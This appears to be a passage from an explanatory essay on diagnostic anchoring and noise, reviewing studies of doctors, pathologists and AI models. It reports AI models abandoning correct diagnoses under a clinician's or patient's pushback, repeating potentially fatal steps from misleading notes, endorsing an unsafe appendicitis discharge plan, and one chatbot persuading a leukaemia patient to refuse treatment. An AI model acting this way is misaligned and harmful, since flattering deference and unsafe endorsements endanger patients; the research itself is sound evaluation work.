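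A list of possible diagnoses may even make doctors less likely to change their minds if it includes the diagnosis they already made. Kourtidis and colleagues found that showing doctors such a list had no consistent effect overall on whether they changed their diagnosis. But among doctors who had made the expected diagnosis, 9.4 percent changed it if it was on the list, compared with 18.9 percent if the researchers had left it out and 18 percent if there was no list. Seeing their own diagnosis on the list may have reassured them, and a chatbot's list might do the same.

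Newman-Toker suggests that doctors attach a level of certainty, such as a percentage, to every diagnosis they record. If doctors had first written "vasculitis, 60 percent", a doctor who later wrote "vasculitis" as a settled fact would have had to notice the change. Recording certainty would also let doctors compare their stated certainty with how often they were right, though it wouldn't stop anyone from misreading a scan.

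### The dogmatism paradox

A philosophical puzzle makes ignoring contrary evidence look reasonable. Saul Kripke devised it, and Gilbert Harman published a version in 1973. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has vasculitis. What she knows must be true, so any evidence against it is misleading. It seems sensible to disregard evidence she knows is misleading, so she can disregard any future evidence against vasculitis, including a scan that shows the masses growing. Each step looks plausible, but the conclusion would justify complete dogmatism.

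Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. The doctor may know the diagnosis before the scan but no longer know it once she has seen the result, and then she no longer knows that the scan is misleading either. Simpson, in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, calls this the standard solution and notes that even misleading evidence can undermine knowledge. For example, a doctor could lose her knowledge of a correct diagnosis after seeing a result from a faulty scanner.

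Kripke pointed out that this reply explains why the doctor can't ignore a scan she has already seen, but not why she shouldn't decide, while she still knows the diagnosis, to ignore future scans. Some philosophers respond that knowing evidence to be misleading doesn't entitle anyone to disregard it. Others think this entitlement is hard to give up, and that we may have to accept some dogmatism.

The puzzle is less troubling for a doctor who thinks in probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, if she is 100 percent sure of a diagnosis, she will stay 100 percent sure after any finding that is possible on that diagnosis, but if she is 99 percent sure, any relevant finding should change her confidence. Suppose she is 99 percent sure and sees a finding that is twice as likely if the patient has another disease. She should still be 98 percent sure, so she is right to think the finding is probably misleading.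 But after seven independent findings like this, she should be only 44 percent sure. If she dismisses each one as probably misleading and forgets it, she will still be 99 percent sure.

The patient in Newman-Toker's case didn't have vasculitis, so his doctors never knew that he did. The argument for ignoring the scans fails because its first step assumes that they knew. But the doctors couldn't have detected this mistake from how certain they felt.

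### Do shared biases weaken the case for deferring to doctors?

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that an expert's opinion counts as evidence only if experts are free of the biases that affect novices, and that they aren't. His examples include judges influenced by anchors and doctors whose treatment decisions depend on whether the options are presented as gains or losses. He also searched for studies of bias in experts and novices, and none of the 17 relevant papers reported that experts were immune. He concludes that nobody has justified treating expert opinion as evidence.

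The evidence shows that experts are prone to this bias too, but they don't have to be free of it for their diagnoses to count as evidence. A diagnosis is evidence if the doctor is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false, and biased doctors can easily meet that standard. A doctor who plays down contrary findings will miss some embolisms but may still be right about most breathless patients.

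Mizrahi would answer that experts are unreliable as well as biased. In an earlier paper he argued that they often do no better than novices or chance, and he asks whether anyone would trust a watch that was right 55 percent of the time. That comparison may be fair for political forecasters, but it is a poor one for doctors. Newman-Toker cites typical estimates of 10 to 15 percent for their rate of diagnostic error. Even a score of 0.22 on the difficult Swiss cases is far better than chance, because the doctors had to name the disease themselves rather than choose between two answers.

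Some of Mizrahi's own sources also suggest that expertise reduces bias. In one, experienced clinicians showed less confirmation bias than students, and in another, fingerprint experts resisted some misleading suggestions better than novices did. But in a third, experienced psychologists overweighted signs of illness even more than novices did. Mizrahi insists that less biased doesn't mean unbiased. Still, deferring to a biased doctor is justified if the doctor is more reliable than the patient, who probably has the same biases and knows much less medicine.

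Critics accused Mizrahi's earlier argument of undermining itself, since it seemed to rely on experts to discredit experts. He replies that his evidence comes from experiments rather than anyone's opinion. That distinction holds for readers who can assess the experiments, but others have to trust the researchers who ran and interpreted them, which is the dependence Hardwig described.

Mizrahi also rejects the defence that people have no alternative to experts. Having only a hammer, he says, doesn't make it a good tool for repairing a smartphone. He suggests that algorithms and AI systems could replace expert judgement in some cases, or make it more reliable and less biased. By his own standard, though, AI systems would first have to be shown to be reliable, and software isn't necessarily free of these biases just because it isn't human.

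His argument is more persuasive about agreement, because a shared bias can make doctor and patient agree. If a patient tells the triage nurse "it's my heart failure again," the nurse may write that down and the doctor may believe it. When the doctor then diagnoses heart failure, the patient may take this as independent confirmation.

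## Do AI systems change a diagnosis when the evidence changes?

Researchers can test AI systems with the same misleading cases that they use to test doctors. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0, both now obsolete, 42 written cases. The cases came from five experiments in which misleading information had lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 265 residents in Dutch hospitals.

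In three of the experiments, the misleading information was part of the case. One patient had stomach cancer, but the researchers added that the patient smoked, regularly took anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer, all of which suggest an ulcer. Other cases described the patient as aggressive or distrustful. Such details lowered accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points for the residents, 21 for ChatGPT 4.0 and 9 for ChatGPT 3.5.

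In the other two experiments, the cases stayed the same, but the residents had first read about a disease that resembled them. The residents' accuracy fell by 15 points. ChatGPT 4.0 received the same material in the same prompt, and its accuracy didn't fall. In one of these experiments, the researchers also told it to keep the earlier task in mind, which made no difference.

These figures are less precise than they look. ChatGPT 4.0's results didn't differ significantly from the residents' in any of the first three experiments, and the finding that it appeared unaffected in the other two is based on only 12 cases. Bias also may not explain all of the lost accuracy. Anti-inflammatory painkillers cause ulcers, so a good diagnostician should think an ulcer somewhat more likely after reading about them. A patient's rudeness is usually much weaker evidence of any particular disease.

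Still, it matters where the misleading information comes from. A doctor who saw a case of hepatitis this morning may be too quick to suspect it this afternoon, but a chatbot given only the afternoon patient's information can't make that mistake. The painkillers and the father's ulcer, however, are in the patient's history, so they could mislead both a doctor and a chatbot into diagnosing an ulcer.

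### Answering before the facts are in

Schmidt's cases were complete from the start, but a patient's story usually comes out in pieces. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split 1,035 multiple-choice cases into pieces and gave them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the models saw the question first and were told to wait until they had enough information to answer. They could change their answers later.

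The models gave more than 55 percent of their answers within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, answered 99.9 percent of cases before receiving any facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7 percent.

In another version, the researchers revealed the same facts in the same order but asked the question last. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 600 medical exam cases.

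| Model | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last | All pieces in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 93.3 |
| Med42-70B | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 85.3 |

(Claude's question-first figures leave out the 22 percent of cases in which it never answered.)

The better models changed their answers when the evidence changed. GPT-5-mini went from wrong to right in 20.0 percent of these cases and from right to wrong in 1.7 percent. Its first answer was wrong in 23.5 percent of cases, so it corrected about 85 percent of its early mistakes and changed only about 2 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Across the commercial models, corrections were up to 10.6 times as common as changes from right to wrong. Some small models, such as Qwen2.5-3B, changed more answers from right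 to wrong than from wrong to right.

When the question came last, the models' answers were on average 20 points more accurate than the first answers they gave when it came earlier. GPT-5-mini's final answers, however, were almost as accurate as when the question came last, so asking last mainly helps people who would otherwise act on its first answer. Answering early had a more lasting effect on Med42-70B, whose final answers were still 11 points less accurate than when the question came last.

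These results probably overstate the models' ability. The correct diagnosis was always among the options, and the complete facts usually pointed to it clearly. A real illness may never produce such clear facts.

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) took 1,050 published case reports and revealed about 26 findings per case, one at a time. Three leading models had already marked the point at which the findings first singled out one of ten possible diagnoses. Nine other models then had to decide after each finding whether to wait or answer. Waiting was more important in this test because an answer ended the case.

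All nine models often answered at the wrong time. Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99 percent of cases. When the researchers switched on extended reasoning in seven of the models, the rate of early answers rose to between 94 and 99.7 percent. Blocking every answer until the marked point raised accuracy by 30 to 48 points in cases where a model would have answered too soon.

But a model can also wait too long. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tested separately, gave no answer in 60 percent of cases, although it was one of the three models that had marked when the evidence was sufficient. Its accuracy was 34 percent, but rose to 85 percent when the researchers added a library of findings that distinguish similar diseases and had the model review each proposed diagnosis in a separate context, quoting the patient's findings exactly.

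Feng and colleagues also changed the order of the findings that came before the marked point, and this changed the outcome in 29 to 53 percent of cases. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a doctor learns a fixed set of facts shouldn't affect the final probabilities. Some of the changes in outcome are expected, because a model that answers early has seen different facts in each version. But even when a model reached the marked point both times, with nearly the same probabilities, it often ended with a different outcome.

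### Do the models know when not to answer?

Rao's strict scoring couldn't show that models settle on a diagnosis too early. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested this more directly by removing the correct option from exam questions. They told five models they could decline to answer, but the models still chose a wrong option in 55 to 81 percent of questions from one exam collection and 53 to 82 percent from another. Telling the models to be cautious reduced the average rate from about 70 percent to 48 percent.

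Choosing the least bad option in an exam is different from misdiagnosing a patient, and the researchers didn't test how often doctors would do the same. Their other results are closer to ordinary use. When a question lacked important details but contained no obvious sign of danger, the models gave specific guidance in 73 to 96 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 36 percent when such a question sounded urgent. A stomach ache that began a few hours ago may well sound harmless, as Williams's did to the clinic.

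Handler and colleagues also used requests that doctors had designed to provoke unsafe answers. One was for notes sending a five-year-old home with antibiotics despite fever and several classic signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Overall, Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the five models on these requests and worst on the questions with no correct option. Premature closure in AI may therefore be several different weaknesses, and a good score on one test doesn't rule out the others.

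### When the model has to ask

In all these tests, someone else chose which facts the model received. Doctors have to decide what to ask, and AI systems do much worse when they have to do the same. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models that had to question a patient were 13 to 39 points less accurate than when they received the same case as a complete record.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds, and the models had to request each test result. They obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the third, when several did not request genetic results that doctors need to choose a treatment.

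Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66 percent were still not fully right at the end. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring and compare the models to novice clinicians. But the standard for a correct answer also rose each round. By the third, a model often had to give the exact genetic subtype, and half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round no longer earned full marks. A model that kept answering "acute myeloid leukaemia" could lose marks without being wrong about the disease. No clinicians took the test, so the comparison with novices relies on earlier research about how novices think.

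Which questions a model asks seems to matter more than how many it asks. In *MedRoundsQA*, the most accurate model, Kimi-K2.5, collected only 14 percent of the items on the researchers' list. In Braitsch's test, models that obtained more of the information were more accurate, perhaps because the stronger models knew which results to request.

Asking the right questions is especially important when a patient has more than one illness. The earlier example presented heart failure and a blood clot as alternative explanations for a patient's breathlessness, but a patient can have both. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.6, interviewed simulated patients with one to four conditions. No model identified a patient's exact set of conditions in more than 10 percent of cases.

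That score is harsh, because one extra diagnosis counts as failure. A controlled experiment gives better evidence of anchoring. Researchers created patients with two equally severe conditions and began each interview with symptoms of one of them. GPT-5.6 found that condition about twice as often as the other. When the opening included symptoms that both conditions shared, it found the other condition in 51 percent of cases, up from 37 percent. Making it continue for up to 20 questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

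A patient who opens with "it feels like my heart failure again" may affect which questions a chatbot asks, much as a triage note affects which tests a doctor orders. The models also did poorly when they had the whole record, so better questions would solve only part of the problem.

### How a doctor's opinion steers the model

A diagnosis can also change for reasons other than new evidence. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how AI systems respond to a doctor's opinion. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight models in a total of 21 settings, which could differ, for example, in how much reasoning a model did.

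Each model first listed possible diagnoses on its own. It then received the case again with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the notes came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the rate at which models listed it rose by an average of 20 percentage points. Some of this improvement must come from copying the notes. When the notes left out the right diagnosis, the rate fell by an average of 5 points, but the effect varied greatly between models. GPT-4o's rate fell by 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

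Models also repeated steps from the misleading notes that independent clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Over 20 attempts per case, GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of these steps at least once, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting. Keeping only the steps that appeared in most attempts removed many of the potentially fatal ones.

The researchers then argued with the models about their diagnoses. They define corrigibility as how often a model that starts with the wrong diagnosis switches to the right one when a clinician argues for it, and resilience as how often a model that starts with the right diagnosis keeps it when a clinician argues for a wrong one. An ideal model would score 100 percent on both.

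The table gives three of the results. The last two columns show what a doctor could learn from the model's response, assuming that exactly one of the two, the doctor or the model, is right and that each is equally likely to be.

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Chance the doctor is right if the model gives way | Chance the doctor is right if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% | 51% | Close to 0% |
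| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 54% | 65% | 20% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% | 94% | 81% | 44% |

GPT-4o accepted almost every argument, right or wrong, so its agreement is no evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning resisted both right and wrong arguments. If it does change its diagnosis to match the doctor's, that is fairly good evidence for the doctor's diagnosis, but its refusal should lower the doctor's confidence only slightly, from 50 to 44 percent.

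Whether a model that resists wrong arguments is safer depends on how often the doctor is right when the two disagree. If the doctor is right in half of the disagreements, GPT-5 without reasoning ends up with the right diagnosis in 70 percent of them and GPT-5 with reasoning in 60 percent. GPT-5 with reasoning does better only if the doctor is right in fewer than about 40 percent. A specialist and a medical student might therefore want different settings.

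In 20 of the 21 settings, models accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than an implausible one, as they should. The effect of giving reasons varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis 46 percent of the time when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and 17 percent when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse, abandoning the right diagnosis 43 percent of the time with reasons and 74 percent without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, though they didn't test this explanation.

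Models also give more weight to doctors than to laypeople. In *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven models first diagnosed a case from the full facts. They were then given the same wrong diagnosis from either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training. Every model was 5 to 38 points less accurate when the wrong diagnosis came from the clinicians than when it came from the neighbours.

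It is reasonable to give clinicians' opinions more weight than a neighbour's, because they are better evidence. In this comparison, though, the suggested diagnosis was always wrong, so giving it any weight could only make the models' answers worse. Some models gave it far too much weight. MedGemma-27B, another medical model, replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 31 percent of all cases after it received the clinicians' suggestion, which contained no new information about the patient. In 97 percent of these replacements, the new diagnosis matched the suggestion.

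Written records can have the same effect. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a *Lancet Digital Health* study of 20 models, which accepted false medical claims more often when the claims appeared in realistic discharge notes than in social media conversations. A mistaken diagnosis of vasculitis in a patient's notes could therefore mislead both an AI system and the next doctor.

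Lopez and colleagues found a simple partial remedy, which was to begin the clinician's notes with a statement of uncertainty. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash then no longer lost accuracy from misleading notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than it had alone. All three still benefited from the expert's notes. The researchers also recommend asking a highly agreeable model for its diagnosis before telling it your own.

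### When the patient objects

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 an AI system convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse. His son contacted two doctors whose study the AI had cited, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him.

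The researchers tested how nine models respond when a patient insists on a wrong diagnosis without adding any new symptoms. Another AI model played the patient in 1,391 cases. After three objections, the tested models had adopted the patient's diagnosis 23 percent of the time on average, and 32 percent when that diagnosis resembled the right one. In half of its conversations, Gemma-3-27B accepted a disease that the researchers had made up, but Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

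When the patient expressed only mild doubt and didn't suggest a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65 percent of conversations. Most of the changes across the experiment came after the first objection. Asking "are you sure?" is a poor way to check a chatbot's diagnosis, because the patient can't tell whether a changed answer corrects a mistake or just goes along with the doubt.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models behind the free versions of two popular chatbots, adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis less often, in 11 and 16 percent of conversations. But they changed their leading diagnosis in 30 and 42 percent, often to one that neither they nor the patient had first suggested. On exam cases, both lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy. Extended reasoning, which the researchers had switched off, might have made the models more resistant, as it did with GPT-5 in Lopez's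 experiment.

Training a model for medicine seems to make it less easily swayed by patients but not by doctors. When a patient suggested a plausible alternative, MedGemma-27B changed its diagnosis in 48 percent of conversations, compared with 79 percent for the general model it was built from. Yet it was among the models that clinicians misled most easily in the experiment with neighbours. It may have learned from medical text that doctors are usually right.

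*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that models agreed with a false medical claim nearly three times as often when it challenged an earlier answer as when it was part of the original question, though still only 7 percent of the time. Asking the model before giving your own view is still useful because your opinion hasn't influenced its first answer. That answer stays useful if you write it down before arguing with the model.

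### Starting again

Doctors and AI systems can both settle on a diagnosis too early, give the opening details too much weight and trust a wrong label from a colleague. Of these researchers, only Schmidt and colleagues compared the models with doctors on the same cases, so it is harder to say which is worse. The doctors described earlier tended to explain away contrary findings. Chatbots can do that too, but they also abandon correct diagnoses when someone merely objects.

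The clearest difference is that a chatbot is easier to free from an earlier diagnosis than a doctor is. A chatbot repeats "constipation" mainly because that diagnosis is already in the conversation, so starting a new session with memory switched off removes its influence. The doctors who treated the brain tumour as vasculitis had no such way to discard a diagnosis they had believed for four months.

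The table of exam cases gives some idea of how much a patient might gain by restarting the conversation. Med42-70B was right in 85 percent of cases when it received all the pieces of a case in one message. When it answered early, its final answers were right in 68 percent. GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing from receiving everything at once, because it had already corrected most of its early mistakes. None of these researchers tested patients who restarted a conversation after a wrong diagnosis, so the benefit in practice is uncertain.

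A patient who wants to try this should put all the facts into one message, leave out every diagnosis so far and ask the question at the end. Williams could have written that the pain began suddenly in the night, got worse over several hours despite laxatives, and that he was now vomiting. The message should mention that the laxatives failed, because that is a fact about his illness, but not "probably constipated", which was the clinic's opinion and which he could weigh himself after reading the answer.

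Starting again doesn't remove a misleading detail from the history, such as the father's ulcer, or add a symptom that nobody has asked about. The patient also still remembers the first diagnosis and may unintentionally choose the facts that fit it.

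## Would the same case get the same diagnosis twice?

A chatbot's second diagnosis, given in a fresh session, may differ from its first because the earlier conversation no longer influences it, or just by chance. Doctors' diagnoses vary too. The physician Joann Elmore once had a skin biopsy that received three independent interpretations, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. That experience inspired *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), a large test of how often pathologists agree with each other and with their own earlier diagnoses.

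Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They distinguish it from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. A bathroom scale is biased if it always adds two kilos, and noisy if it shows a different weight each time you step on it.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two judgements match, but it can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two pathologists read the same 100 biopsies, each calls 10 of them malignant, and they agree on 90. If each had picked 10 biopsies at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, with about 1 called malignant by both and 81 called benign by both.

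A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, the pathologists both say "malignant" on five biopsies and "benign" on 85, and they disagree on the other 10. So although they agree on 90 percent of the biopsies, when one of them calls a biopsy malignant, there is only an even chance that the other does too.

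Correcting for chance agreement can even reverse which of two judgements looks more consistent. In *Towards a New Standard*, two pathologists assessed microscope images of breast tissue. They agreed 98.6 percent of the time on whether a specimen was suitable for assessment, and 97.3 percent on whether it contained a tumour. But kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.65 for suitability and 0.94 for tumours. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 96 percent agreement on suitability, presumably because nearly every specimen was suitable, and only about 53 percent on tumours.

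For numerical scores, such as a depression rating, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between patients rather than from differences between repeated scores for the same patient. If patients' typical scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and repeated scores for one patient have a standard deviation of 2, the intraclass correlation is 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.8. If the patients were more alike, with typical scores that had a standard deviation of only 2, the same noise would lower the correlation to 0.5.

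### When pathologists read the same slide again

Elmore's team had 187 US pathologists classify skin biopsies, each on a single glass slide, into five classes that call for different treatment. At least eight months later, 118 of them read the same slides again without being told they were repeats. They put a slide in the same class 67 percent of the time (kappa 0.57). Two different pathologists agreed 55 percent of the time (kappa 0.42).

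| Class | Same pathologist agrees on second reading | Another pathologist agrees | Pathologists agree with expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma still confined to the surface layer | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV: early invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V: more advanced invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |

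(The first two columns of percentages group slides by the first reading, and the last groups them by the panel's diagnosis.)

Two pathologists disagreed about 45 of every 100 slides, and a single pathologist who read the same slides twice changed the class of 33. Much of the disagreement between doctors may therefore come from each doctor's own inconsistency. Most of the changes were between neighbouring classes. Of the slides that pathologists first put in class I, they called only 3 percent invasive melanoma the second time.

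The pathologists made many more errors than their inconsistency reveals. When two diagnoses of the same case differ, at least one is wrong, so a change in 33 percent of cases implies an error rate of at least 16.5 percent. The error rate was 48 percent when measured against a panel of three experienced specialists. Pathologists shared many of the mistakes. When the panel had chosen class II, they chose class I in 63 percent of readings. The panel could also be wrong, since no laboratory test settles which class is right, but the pathologists still did poorly on the middle classes when the standard was the most common answer among all of them.

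The researchers deliberately chose many difficult slides, so these figures are worse than would be expected in ordinary practice. About 83 percent of real biopsies of this kind are in class I, which made up only 10 percent of the test. Elmore and colleagues estimate that the panel would confirm 82.8 percent of diagnoses in practice. But the rate varies by diagnosis, so the figure for a patient's own diagnosis is more useful to them than the overall one. The panel would confirm 92 percent of class I diagnoses but only 51 percent of class IV and 26 percent of class II.

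Breast biopsies follow a similar pattern. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) had 115 pathologists read 60 slides each and compared their readings with an expert panel's diagnoses rather than with each other. The pathologists matched the panel on 96 percent of invasive cancers, 84 percent of early cancers confined to the milk ducts, and 87 percent of benign samples. For atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancer, they matched it only 48 percent of the time. Overall, they matched it on 75 percent of readings. Before discussing the slides, the three panel members had agreed unanimously on 75 percent of cases.

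This test was also weighted towards difficult slides. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports an estimate that the panel would confirm 92.3 percent of diagnoses in practice, but only about 38 percent of diagnoses of atypia. In biopsies of the womb lining, agreement was also generally worst for the borderline category between benign and cancerous, according to the review *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists*, though it ranged from 7 to 98 percent across six studies. A range that wide suggests that agreement depends as much on the choice of slides and readers as on the disease.

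Pathologists have some idea which cases are uncertain. In the breast study, they matched the panel on 81 percent of the slides they rated as easier and 62 percent of those they rated as harder. So it is worth asking a pathologist, like an emergency doctor, whether they found the case difficult.

Some disagreements do little harm. Dr. Bloom, a pathologist, told CAP Today that the choice between atypia and a low-grade early cancer is unimportant if the woman will have the same operation either way. That is fair, but the diagnosis may still affect later monitoring and how frightened the patient is.

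### Two interviews with the same patient

Unlike a glass slide, which stays the same between readings, a patient's story can change from one interview to the next. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, researchers at 11 hospitals and universities tested the new criteria. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, on different occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

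If two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30 percent of patients, roughly the average across the trial sites, a kappa of 0.28 means that when the first clinician diagnoses it, the second does too about half the time. For post-traumatic stress disorder, which clinicians diagnosed in nearly half of the patients at the two sites that tested it, the second clinician repeats the diagnosis about 82 percent of the time.

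The patients may account for some of the disagreement, because a person can describe their mood differently on different days or remember something new. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the trials, also points out that depression and anxiety often occur together. Clinicians could therefore notice the same symptoms and name different disorders. A new diagnosis for the mixture didn't help, since its kappa was about zero.

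Agreement also varied by location. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at a site in San Antonio. A single published kappa for a disease can therefore be a poor guide to how consistently doctors at a particular clinic diagnose it.

Researchers also disagree about how high kappa should be. In the field trials, a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good" and 0.20 to 0.39 as "questionable". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, 2012), a letter written before the results came out, objected to accepting such values because researchers studying children's skin lesions had described values of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". The objection is reasonable, because calling a value "good" doesn't make the diagnosis more repeatable. But a fair comparison also has to account for how agreement was tested. The field trial clinicians would probably have agreed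 more often if they had both watched the same recorded interview, which is how researchers tested some diagnoses for the previous edition.

Even a high kappa wouldn't show that a diagnosis is right. The report on the field trials gives fever as an example. Two doctors can easily agree that a patient has a fever, but patients with a fever don't all have the same disease.

### When an AI model gets the same case again

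AI models make it much easier to test repeatability, because a model in a fresh session can't remember the case. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to look for problems with patients' medicines in English health records. The researchers ran the model ten times on each record, and software scored every review from 0 to 1 by how well it matched a clinician's findings.

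Only 27 of 190 patients, or 14 percent, got highly consistent reviews, defined as scores with a standard deviation below 0.1. For the average patient, the best and worst of the ten reviews were 0.55 points apart. Little of this variation came from the scoring software, whose own scores varied about a fifth as much. The figures could understate how much the reviews differed, because two reviews that make different mistakes can get the same score.

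The model was much more consistent about whether a patient had any problem, at least when it had found one. It flagged the same patient on another run 96 percent of the time, but when it found no problem, another run also found none only 63 percent of the time. So a patient whose review found nothing would have had more than a one in three chance of being flagged if the model had been run again. A medication review also leaves more room for variation than a diagnosis, since it can list several problems and several remedies.

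Results are steadier on other tasks. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues had three small open models from 2024 estimate anxiety and depression from transcripts of people talking for a minute or two about life in lockdown. Each model scored all 111 people three times. The intraclass correlation across the three runs was between 0.89 and 0.96 for Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, around the level statisticians call excellent. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression.

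But the steady scores weren't especially accurate. Gemma-2-9B's estimates had a correlation of only 0.48 with the speakers' own answers to a standard questionnaire, where 1 would mean that it ranked everyone in the right order. It was the most consistent of the three models, yet it did no better than Phi-4 on anxiety and worse on depression. Phi-4 seems to have consistently mistaken "erm" for a sign of anxiety. Its anxiety estimates improved slightly when transcription software left out many of the speakers' hesitations.

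Each model had to cite words from the transcript as evidence, and these words varied more than the scores did. When Phi-4 scored the same person's depression twice, only about 38 percent of all the words it cited appeared both times. Different models often gave similar scores while citing almost entirely different words. A chatbot that gives a patient the same diagnosis twice may therefore explain it differently each time.

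*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that models are more consistent than doctors. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to discuss services such as cancer screening and dietary advice with two imaginary patients. The median standard deviation of the models' ratings was 0.40 to 0.55, depending on the patient and the length of the visit, compared with 0.77 to 1.39 among 137 doctors who answered the same survey in 2017.

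However, the researchers measured this spread by telling each model to play 137 different doctors, with ages, specialities and working hours that matched the survey, and comparing its ratings across these roles. They didn't repeat an identical question or compare one model with another. The 137 real doctors had different training and experience, so it is not surprising that their ratings varied more than a single model's. A fairer test of noise would compare a model's repeated answers with those of one doctor who answers the survey twice.

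Low variation also made the models more uniform in one weakness, which was leaving out lifestyle advice. On several services involving advice about diet, exercise or weight, where the doctors were divided, 38 percent of the doctors said they would probably raise the subject, compared with only 9 percent of the simulated doctors. If the advice would have helped, a patient would have been more likely to hear it from a randomly chosen doctor than from these more consistent models.

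None of these researchers had both doctors and models judge the same cases twice, so it isn't clear which are less consistent. The evidence suggests that consistency depends heavily on the task for both. Pathologists are more consistent when diagnosing advanced melanoma than moderately abnormal moles. One AI model gives consistent depression scores, while another gives inconsistent medication reviews.

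### The same facts in different words

Patients rarely describe their illness in the same words twice, and a language model isn't guaranteed to give the same diagnosis for two descriptions with the same meaning. Feng's team found that the order of the facts can also affect the diagnosis.

Changing the wording of a description can change its medical meaning. In Bean's experiment, a headache that came on "suddenly" got a different response from one that didn't, as it should have, because a sudden severe headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. A changed answer can be counted as noise only if both descriptions contain the same medical information.

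Changes to the input also affect some models less than others. Avnat and colleagues got similar results whether they laid out their instructions in paragraphs, bullet points or a mixture. Llama-3.1-8B was much more sensitive in the mental health test, where its intraclass correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.38 when transcription software got about 10 percent of the words wrong. Every run used the same faulty transcript, so the errors had made the model's scores less repeatable as well as changing them.

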